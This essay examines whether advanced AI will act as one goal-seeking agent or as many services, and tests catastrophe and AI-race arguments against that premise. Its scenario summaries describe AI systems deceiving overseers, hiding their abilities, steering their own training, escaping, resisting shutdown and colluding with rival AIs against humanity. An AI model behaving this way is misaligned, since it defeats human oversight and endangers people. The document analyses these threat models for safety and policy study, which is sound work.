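# Is advanced AI one agent or many services? The single-agent premise in arguments about catastrophe and about racing

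## What does it mean to treat advanced AI as a single agent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Neither definition specifies how many such systems there would be, or whether they would have goals of their own. Many people who forecast catastrophe imagine a single system that pursues a goal, outstrips its makers and ends up in charge of the world. Many who argue for reaching advanced AI first imagine much the same thing, except that the winner of the race keeps control of the system. An alternative view is that many systems would do limited jobs and together provide general ability. The best-known version is the engineer Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services model.

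The single-agent premise is the assumption that advanced AI will be, or will act as, one goal-seeking actor able to dominate the world. It combines four claims:

- Goal-directedness: the AI chooses its actions, over long spans, to bring about some state of the world.
- Unity: the capability sits in one system, or in copies and allies that pursue one shared end.
- Decisive lead: one AI or its owner gets far enough ahead to overcome all rivals.
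- Lasting control: the lead hardens into a permanent world order under one decision-maker.

Writers on the subject call a world unipolar when one power dominates it and multipolar when several share it. If all four claims hold, the world becomes unipolar and stays that way. If only some hold, the outcome may still be dangerous, but in a different way that probably calls for different precautions.

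Suppose a stock of computers can run enough AI to do the work of 10,000 skilled engineers, scientists and managers. One system could use all of that capability to pursue a lasting goal, such as raising a chip manufacturer's output over the next thirty years. Or 10,000 copies of one model could serve 10,000 clients, with one copy doing a bakery's accounts while another checks the data from a drug trial. Or different systems from different developers, each good at a few things, could sell their work to one another in a market. All three arrangements could get the same amount of work done in a day.

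### When many parts count as one agent

Loosely, an agent is anything whose behavior one can predict by assuming that it has a goal and acts sensibly to reach it. In the usual mathematical version, the agent assigns each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. These conditions are easy to meet. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that a system that takes no actions, or acts only once, can meet the formal conditions for rational choice.

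In the single-agent premise, goal-directedness also requires the system's choices to be consistent over months or years and to aim at something beyond the current task. The chip system meets this requirement. If a supplier fails, it finds another, and if a regulator blocks one site, it looks for a second. Someone who knew its thirty-year goal could predict both moves. The copy that does the bakery's accounts also has a goal, in a weak sense, but it has nothing left to pursue once the books balance.

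Unity is harder to judge because inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based only on behavior, which counts a group as one agent when an observer can successfully predict it by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The paper's example is actor-critic algorithms, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to maximize the critic's prediction, and the critic tries to make that prediction accurate, so neither component is maximizing the reward itself. Yet the pair behaves like one agent that does maximize it.

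Two conditions keep the test from being too easy to pass. First, the one-agent model has to preserve the causal relationships in the detailed model, so that it also correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed part of the system. Second, Jørgensen and colleagues count an agent as non-trivial only if its behavior varies with its circumstances, because any behavior is "rational" for something that values all outcomes equally. They also treat collective agency as a matter of degree and measure how much of it different voting rules produce in a group of voters.

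Treating the 10,000 copies as one agent predicts very little as long as the bakery and the drug company want unrelated things. It would predict more if the copies shared some leaning from their common training and acted on it together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents may be copies of a single base model, which reduces misalignment within the group. They list this among the advantages digital agents have over human organizations in coordinating. A shared base model also makes the single-agent view more plausible for the copies than for a market of different models.

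The market is also a hard case. Jørgensen and colleagues list buyers and sellers, along with an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator, as groups that might intuitively count as one agent without a leader or even a common objective. Drexler, however, thinks nobody can usefully regard competing AI services as a single agent, partly because a client can talk to one provider or to its competitor, and a model that merges the two leaves that option out. This seems right for a market in which clients do switch providers and get independent answers, but those conditions need to be checked for each market.

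### A decisive lead and an order that lasts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the decisive lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage.

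The older term for lasting control is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not mention AI. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code whose followers favor one another, if the code spread to everyone and produced coordinated action. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain a great variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

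Lasting control can therefore exist without any AI. It can also exist without a decisive lead, since a world republic might come about by agreement. The other claims can also hold separately. An AI could pursue one goal for decades while others remained equally powerful, so it would be goal-directed and unified without being ahead. A company could gain a decisive lead from a collection of AI tools with no goals beyond their tasks, and the company would then be the agent to worry about.

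A lead can also lapse before anyone turns it into control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world, though it is unclear whether it could have. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that a few bombs used without moral constraint might have been enough. Another countered that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace commented that even if the country might have dominated the world this way, any small group inside it would have found it hard to do so.

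The four claims are independent only in the sense that each can be true while another is false. They may still make one another more likely. For example, Bostrom argued in the 2014 book that an AI that is a single unified agent would not have to fear a coup by a smaller faction within itself, as human conspirators do. Unity therefore makes a lead easier to exploit. Anyone who estimates the probability of each claim separately and multiplies the results will probably underestimate the chance that the whole premise is true.

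| Claim | One system with a lasting goal | 10,000 copies with different clients | Market of different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Holds | Only within each client's task | For some sellers at most |
| Unity | Holds | Fails, unless the copies act on a shared leaning | Fails, unless the sellers start to act together |
| Decisive lead | Depends on what rivals have | Fails for each copy; possible for the owner | Fails for each seller while the market stays competitive |
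| Lasting control | Possible if it gains a lead and uses it | Possible for the owner | Fails for each seller; possible for a government over the market |

How the capability is arranged largely settles whether the AI is goal-directed and unified, but it does much less to settle the lead or what follows from it. The chip system is not a world power if forty others like it exist. The developer that owns the 10,000 copies might pull far ahead of everyone even if no copy ever pursues anything beyond its client's job. Evidence about what kind of AI developers build therefore cannot settle by itself whether anyone will dominate the world.

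### Where the picture came from

The early texts are less committed to a single machine than one might expect. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined several machines that communicate so as to act as one. He saw this as an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. If the first two were American and Russian, he supposed that they would decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which he called a possible route to world government. Good's account includes both unity and something like lasting control, but he treats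 unity as something to arrange for the sake of economy and peace, rather than as a consequence of the nature of intelligence.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the better-known paper, and it opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

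The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on a single agent or a lasting goal. A thousand design programs working for different laboratories could drive the same feedback. Good nevertheless wrote about a single first machine. He predicted its arrival too early in both papers. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

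Bostrom wrote in the 2005 note that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. The resulting singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress challengers. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but much of his support for this was the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies, which is not evidence about machines. He also allowed that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make certain kinds of singleton harder to form.

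*Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which one AI improves itself, gains a decisive strategic advantage and takes over, but Bostrom presents this as one possible outcome. He asks whether there will be one superintelligent power or many, says the answer depends largely on how fast the transition to superintelligence happens, and spends a chapter on multipolar outcomes. He also defines a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller intellects.

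Theorists had good reasons to model advanced AI as a rational agent. Neither Good in 1965 nor Bostrom in 2005 had a generally capable AI system to study, and the only high-level intelligence anyone knew was an aspect of human minds, which evolved to guide organisms through life. Decision theory described a purposeful mind without the specifically human traits. It let theorists work out what an agent would do from its values and beliefs, without knowing how it worked inside, which was useful when no such system had been built. The agent could have any goal, and this seemed to guard against imagining machines with human feelings.

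Drexler objects that the model discards the content of human minds but keeps their role. He says it tends to come with the assumptions that advanced AI will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by modifying itself, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the world. These are traits of organisms, whereas developers can assemble software from components, train it on pooled data, replace it with a new version and run it only on demand. This seems fair as criticism of a default, though Drexler himself says the assumptions are far from universal. It also doesn't show that nobody will build a system with these traits. Drexler accepts that people have argued persuasively that AI development could move toward mind-like superintelligence, by design or by accident. He asks what share of the possible highly capable systems would tend to develop that way.

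### What is in dispute

Few authors assert all four claims outright, and the evidence that many assume them comes mostly from critics. Tomašev and colleagues write that AI safety research has focused mainly on individual systems, on the assumption that a monolithic AGI will eventually emerge. Their examples include training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning. They show the same habit themselves when they define AGI as a general-purpose AI "system", before arguing that it might be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of many agents. But researchers can use a method for making one system safe without assuming that there will be only one. They assume unity later, if they infer that the whole collection is safe because each system is.

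Drexler also criticizes what he describes as a widespread assumption that any system of rational AI agents will act as a single agent. He attributes the assumption to informal discussions, so it is hard to say how common it was in published work. Some people disagreed early on. In Grace's reading group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that there were reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly, especially if few people saw it coming. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as a special case.

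Like the older picture, Drexler's has AI reaching superintelligent levels and speeding up its own development. He disagrees with the older picture about whether the capability would sit in one system or many, and whether it would come with goals that outlast a task. Christiano's doubt was about the size of the lead. An argument about AI can depend on one of these points without depending on the others. For example, a warning that a system will resist being switched off assumes that the system is goal-directed, whether or not it has rivals. A call to win the race assumes a large lead, but could hold even if the winner had only tools.

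## Which arguments for AI catastrophe need a single agent?

People who expect AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity disagree about how it will happen. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes expectations that range from a single system cooperating at first and then suddenly taking over, to people gradually handing control to AI systems that replace them across the economy and government. Three of the best-known arguments are near the sudden-takeover end of this range: Bostrom's takeover sequence in *Superintelligence*, the story of an escaped AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the scenario *AI 2027*. We can test how far each relies on the single-agent premise by adding several rival AIs of equal strength and seeing which steps still follow.

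### Any goal, similar means

All three arguments rest on two theses from Bostrom's book. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. A very capable system's final goal might be human welfare, or it might be calculating the digits of pi. If this is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. The thesis leaves open which goals developers will actually produce.

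Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different long-term goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to compute more digits of pi has to keep running and keep that goal, and it would benefit from more computers. It could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, because they can switch it off or change its goals, and they own the computers.

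Drexler accepts the first thesis and uses it to limit the second. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligent system can serve a small goal. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making the system more intelligent would not change that. Bostrom's wording of the second thesis covers only "a wide range" of goals, and his discussion assumes goals that concern the future. For a task with a limited scope and a deadline, gathering resources for the long term is wasteful, so developers who optimize for efficiency would tend to remove that behavior and any planning for it.

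Drexler also reports an example that seems to count against his objection. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could give a machine reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal covers a narrow subject but sets no limit on effort, because a player can always search further for a better move. A system that has to pick a decent move in ten seconds on one computer has much less reason to expand. Drexler's objection therefore depends on limits on time and resources, which a narrow subject does not supply.

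The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith replies to this kind of objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He applies instrumental convergence only to systems that plan, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and understand fairly accurately what power over people would achieve. He imagines such a system running an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but it has acquired the goal of supplying only town A. If hacking into more computers would help town A, the system is in a position to know this. It might in principle never consider seizing power, but its planning would have to skip over this fact every time. Carlsmith thinks this sounds like "a delicate dance", but he allows that training might achieve it, since developers will penalize any power grab they can see.

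Drexler and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to. Carlsmith's version of the thesis does not cover a translation system, and Drexler's notion of a service does not include a grid controller that plans far ahead in pursuit of a faulty goal. They differ over how easily developers can keep a system that understands the world from using that understanding beyond its task.

Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The AIs learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they got no direct reward for this. The game was a bounded task, so limiting a task does not prevent a system from seizing resources within the limits. The experiment gives no evidence that a system would reach outside them, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the players did.

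### Bostrom's takeover sequence

Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that depends on them for improvements. It then becomes better at designing AI than they are and improves itself in an intelligence explosion, gaining skills such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. Next it prepares in secret, perhaps by hiding its abilities or escaping onto the internet. Finally, once it is strong enough to act openly, it removes people because they are a threat or because it wants to use the planet for something else.

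The "treacherous turn" connects the last two phases. An AI with unfriendly goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and strikes once it is strong enough to win. We would therefore expect good behavior in tests from both a safe AI and a dangerous one that understands its position.

Bostrom's scenario requires a goal-directed AI from the start, since only a system whose goals extend into the distant future has a reason to wait. It also assumes that a single AI carries out the plan and that no faction inside it gives the plan away. The AI then gains a decisive lead through the intelligence explosion and lasting control by winning.

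Suppose there are four rival AIs of equal strength with different goals. Each still has a reason to behave well while weak, because that reason depends on its relationship with its own developer. Each also still has a reason to seek power. But it no longer follows that the strike would succeed, because an AI that could defeat every human institution might still lose to the other three. Waiting also becomes risky, since a rival may pull ahead or the developer may replace the AI. An AI in that position might strike early at poor odds, and people could then get a warning they wouldn't get in the original sequence. The rivals might also ally against people, which would restore much of the original threat.

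Bostrom does not claim that his scenario covers this case, but he considers ways a singleton could still form after a multipolar start, including a second jump in capability and a treaty. He thinks rivals would make lasting control less likely at first but would not rule it out later.

### One escaped AI

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which is about as unified as a system could be. Sable runs on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and the book compares this to 200,000 brains that share memories. In sixteen hours it produces more than a trillion units of thought. If each were one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. AI in Context's *Differences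 between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the main passages.

Galvanic has given Sable a set of mathematics problems. Sable solves a few but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it would attract too much attention. It also arranges its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep. Later it breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) with ones it has chosen. It builds obedient versions of itself that are each smarter in one field, including one for biomedicine. These specialists resemble Drexler's services, except that their client is Sable. The story goes on to a global pandemic and the end of humanity.

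AI in Context's 40-minute video of the story replaces the single mind with many separate copies that reason in ordinary text. The video suggests that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. This change shows that the plot does not need Sable's unusual architecture. The copies are still unified in the sense that matters here, because they work together.

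In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* Their best guess is that some threshold separates today's AIs from ones that can develop their own technologies, much as one separated humans from chimpanzees, and that the first AI to cross it would have no rivals for a while. They note that ChatGPT was basically alone in its class when it was released, but concede that others caught up. They also say that a story about factions of AIs would have been harder to write. In their view, the argument does not require the threshold, because it hardly matters whether one AI or a collection of AIs takes power at humanity's expense.

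*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* also considers what several equal AIs would do. They might build a joint successor, merge, or respect one another's property while ignoring ours. One objection is that an AI that robs people would look untrustworthy to the other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody concludes a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. They define "a single AI" as any amount of powerful machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as it grows. A stable alliance of AIs might count as one under that definition, so whether there is one AI or many becomes partly a question of wording, as Good thought it would be for his communicating machines.

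The comparison with hens works only if every strong AI regards people roughly as a farmer regards hens. In the book, this premise rests on a separate argument that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its developers intend, so any developer's superintelligence would end up with alien ones. If that is right, adding rival AIs changes little. But if one AI in four did care about people, people would not necessarily lose everything once the AIs had coordinated. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this exception but do not expect it to apply.

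*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the story of Sable as deliberately slow, and says Galvanic could have just told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. A faster version would leave rivals less time to respond, but it would also depend more on a decisive lead.

### A takeover with two AIs

The third argument, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), already includes a rival. It describes, month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain that leads the field and uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking roughly fifty times as fast as a person. OpenBrain's staff begin to use the name for the whole group instead of for any one copy. Training has left the group misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended.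 Its aims are to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

Single copies of Agent-4 do not care about being shut down, which happens to them all the time in ordinary work, but the collective does, for much the same reasons as a human organization. This is close to what Drexler calls a "tropism", a tendency of a whole system that emerges from local incentives without any overall plan. He argues that the global economy already pursues all five of Bostrom's means in this way. But a tropism would not explain why Agent-4 also deceives its overseers and plans a successor that will serve its interests, so the story needs the stronger kind of goal-directedness at the level of the group.

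OpenBrain finds evidence of sabotage. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government. In the scenario, December 2027 is the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control.

DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. Each persuades its own country to build up weapons, and in 2029 they propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It will supposedly want America and China to flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

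Agent-5 never defeats its strongest rival, so the ending depends on two AIs that together outmatch humanity rather than on one AI with a decisive lead over all others. Each AI is a unified collective, and the two later gain lasting control by agreeing to unite through Consensus-1.

In the scenario's second ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI that is aligned with its oversight committee. *AI 2027*'s summary of this ending also includes a misaligned Chinese superintelligence and a deal, but this time the Chinese AI gets some resources in deep space and people survive. Both endings have two superintelligences, and the stronger one serves people only in the second ending.

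*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same team at AI Futures Project, comes close to a deletion test. It starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are one month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, builds an aligned AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, allies with DeepCent's AI and later spreads to more than a dozen countries. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10% and expect Elara-3 to outgrow them because it has more computing power, so they decide to bargain. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Humanity survives but permanently loses three quarters of what it might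 have had.

The test is confounded because this version also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government more competent, and it has Agent-4 resist its shutdown. Its main author, identified as Steven, is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He followed the branch in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the original scenario, found the rapid turn to a grand treaty a bit too optimistic and thought a world war was possible instead. The American rivals also consolidate, as Elaris absorbs one competitor and the government then sells Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that competition makes people safer, but it does show which step in the argument a rival can break. If one strong AI defends people, the others may have to bargain with it.

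### Carlsmith's argument without a ruler

Carlsmith's version of the argument for catastrophe has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with the three properties described above.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
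4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The argument requires goal-directedness throughout but none of the other three claims. The fifth premise is about the combined effect of all the systems, so no single AI has to win. Carlsmith compares the situation to that of chimpanzees, who have no power over the world even though no one person or institution rules it. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and controlled most scientific and economic growth.

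Carlsmith assumes that the AI systems share a defect rather than a goal. They can have different goals and compete fiercely, as long as their developers' methods have failed in similar ways. Adding equal rivals leaves the first four premises mostly intact but makes the fifth harder to defend, because the rivals might check one another. Carlsmith also expects people to have help from more limited AI systems and from ones that behave as intended.

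*The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the EA Forum, makes a similar point in terms of probability. It argues that with one superintelligence, the chance that people are safe is roughly the chance that the system is aligned, while with several, people may need only a critical mass of aligned ones. If there are five AIs, each with an independent 50% chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI is enough to protect people, they are safe about 97% of the time. That falls to 50% if three must be aligned and 3% if all five must be. If the developers all use the same method, so that the AIs succeed or fail together, the chance is 50% in every case. Having several AIs could therefore make people much safer or much less safe than having one, and nobody knows how many would need to be aligned or how independent their failures would be.

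### What the arguments recommend

| Argument | Claims the main version uses | With several equal rivals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover sequence | All four | Deception and power-seeking still follow; a successful strike doesn't | Solve the problem of control before anyone builds the first superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story | All four, though they say the argument does not need a lead | Still works if no strong AI cares about people | A global halt |
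| *AI 2027*, race ending | Goal-directedness, unity within each AI, and lasting control through a merger | Still works if no strong AI defends people | An international deal to slow down |
| Carlsmith | Goal-directedness | Mostly still works; rivals may check one another | Not his subject, though the argument favors preventing power-seeking in every capable system |

If the first superintelligence will control the future, its developers have to get its goals right on the first try. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that with a singleton, all that matters is the alignment programmed into it when it is created. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, where they say Galvanic's decision to continue despite warning signs was, in a sense, "the point of no return". This reasoning is weaker if rivals could contain a failed system,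 because developers might then learn from the failure and try again.

Even with many systems, there would still be a first time when the AIs together could overpower people, and no earlier test would quite reproduce that situation. Carlsmith also doubts that early failures would be enough of a warning. Developers may correct the visible behavior without correcting the goal behind it, more capable systems will be better at avoiding detection, and some companies may go ahead regardless.

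A "pivotal act" is a more aggressive remedy. The term usually means an action that ends the period of acute danger, so that no stray group can suddenly kill everyone with AI or a biological weapon. A commenter gives roughly this definition in the online discussion *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, and notes that Yudkowsky has also applied "pivotal" to ways AI could destroy the world. In the stock example, one aligned AI melts everyone else's GPUs. This is Bostrom's takeover sequence with an aligned AI, and it depends more heavily on a decisive lead than any other remedy does.

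A pivotal act looks more like an act of war when the actor has equal rivals. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves slowly, the first AGI would have to use conventional methods, such as sabotaging other projects through their software and then monitoring everyone. A weak attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear conflict. A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* asks what the successful team would do after melting the GPUs, when every government on Earth would consider it an enemy.

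Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global halt, and the case for one depends much less on the single-agent premise. It holds whether a halt would prevent one dangerous superintelligence or twenty, as long as nobody knows how to make any of them safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen now recommend a deal between all major world powers to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Their reasons include loss of control, but also job losses and the concentration of power in companies and countries, neither of which requires an AI with goals of its own. A halt or a slowdown would be difficult to enforce. Some authority would have to stop every country that has enough chips, and if it could do that permanently, it would have some of the powers of Bostrom's singleton.

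## Which arguments for racing or accelerating need a single agent?

The usual argument for racing starts from the forecast that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive and lasting lead. The right side must therefore build it first, and most people who argue this way mean the United States or a coalition of democracies. In this argument, the AI is an obedient instrument and its owner is the single agent. The argument therefore requires a decisive lead and lasting control, but not an AI with goals of its own.

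This argument also requires that the owner can keep control of the AI, a claim that is not part of the single-agent premise. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that claim, which is why they can accept much of the same forecast and still call for a halt.

### The case for being first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the best-known versions in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might give a military advantage like that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had far better technology than the large Iraqi army and defeated it with few losses.

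Aschenbrenner also argued that racing is a way to be careful, because a country that is two years ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe, while a country that is two months ahead can't. This argument requires only a comfortable lead, provided the leading country will actually slow down. A country that expects its lead to decide everything has a strong reason not to.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar strategy for a group of countries in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and delay their adversaries' access. They would then use military superiority, along with an offer to share the benefits of AI, to bring other countries to their side. In a *Wall Street Journal* article the following January, Amodei (2025) wrote that the incoming Trump administration had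 a chance to establish "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. He thought AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, like "a country of geniuses contained in a data center".

A country of geniuses is a population, so the image doesn't require one mind. The geniuses are united by running in a data center that somebody owns. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that having many incredibly smart entities able to control anything virtual would be a source of great power. He assumed that whoever has them would hold that power.

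By 2026 he was putting more weight on the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which he warned that superhuman intelligence could do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. The possibilities he raised included a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that watches everything anyone does. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay, says he thinks his company must help the United States partly because he is alarmed by the Chinese Communist Party getting ahead.

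In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. It says they mostly need to avoid squandering that lead by making it easier for China to catch up. A country can follow this advice by restricting chip exports, without speeding up its own AI development. The race argument is therefore an argument for keeping a lead over the other side, which a country can widen either by speeding up or by slowing its rival.

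### Dominance and extinction

In their survey of expert opinion, Amadori and colleagues call the race forecast the dominance doctrine. According to this forecast, once AI does most AI research, progress depends on the quality of the best existing AI, so even a small lead widens at an increasing rate. The leader uses its lead to develop weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It can then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programs, by force or by threat.

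Some supporters hope to avoid a strike by having democracies stay ahead and use their lead to press other countries into a nonproliferation agreement. They regard China as a serious contender and generally argue that democracies need to compete, without confidently predicting that they will win.

Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely share this view of how fast and how far AI will progress. Many people on both sides agree that a superintelligence outside human control could defeat any attempt to regain control. The two sides disagree about whether anyone will learn to control such a system before building it. Supporters of a third view, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, reject the forecast that the other two share. They expect AI to take over many human jobs without letting one actor prevail over everyone else.

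The race argument faces a difficulty because a more capable AI is a larger prize for its owner but probably also harder to control. Someone could consistently expect AI to be both enormously powerful and reliably controlled, perhaps because they think alignment is an engineering problem that a well-funded project can solve. But the race argument needs a reason to expect reliable control from a project that is racing, and arguments about the size of the prize don't provide one.

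The owner of the AI may not act as a single agent either. Amadori and colleagues point to the risk of a "snap coup", in which whoever controls the superintelligence, such as an engineer who hid a backdoor in it, subverts the existing political and military authorities. A democracy could then win the race and stop being a democracy, in which case the argument that the right side must win would no longer apply.

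### Deterring a winner

If a decisive lead is possible, rivals have a reason to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a proposal on this. It argues that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens the others whether it succeeds or fails. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' survival.

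Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. Sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks and could extend to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. Their strategy also includes efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to make countries more competitive.

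The proposal relies on states' fear of a rival's decisive lead to keep anyone from gaining one. For this to work, states have to detect a rival's progress in time and have something to attack. A single huge training project in a few data centers is a good target. If progress came from thousands of smaller systems, or from ideas that researchers could use anywhere, there might be nothing whose destruction would stop it. Deterrence in this form therefore seems to require a unified physical project, which the race argument does not require.

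The proposal could also go wrong in a crisis, since a government that believes its rival is weeks from a breakthrough has a reason to strike now. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack one another to enforce controls on AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also examine the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organization RAND. Racing without such an arrangement is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into war.

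### A model of the race

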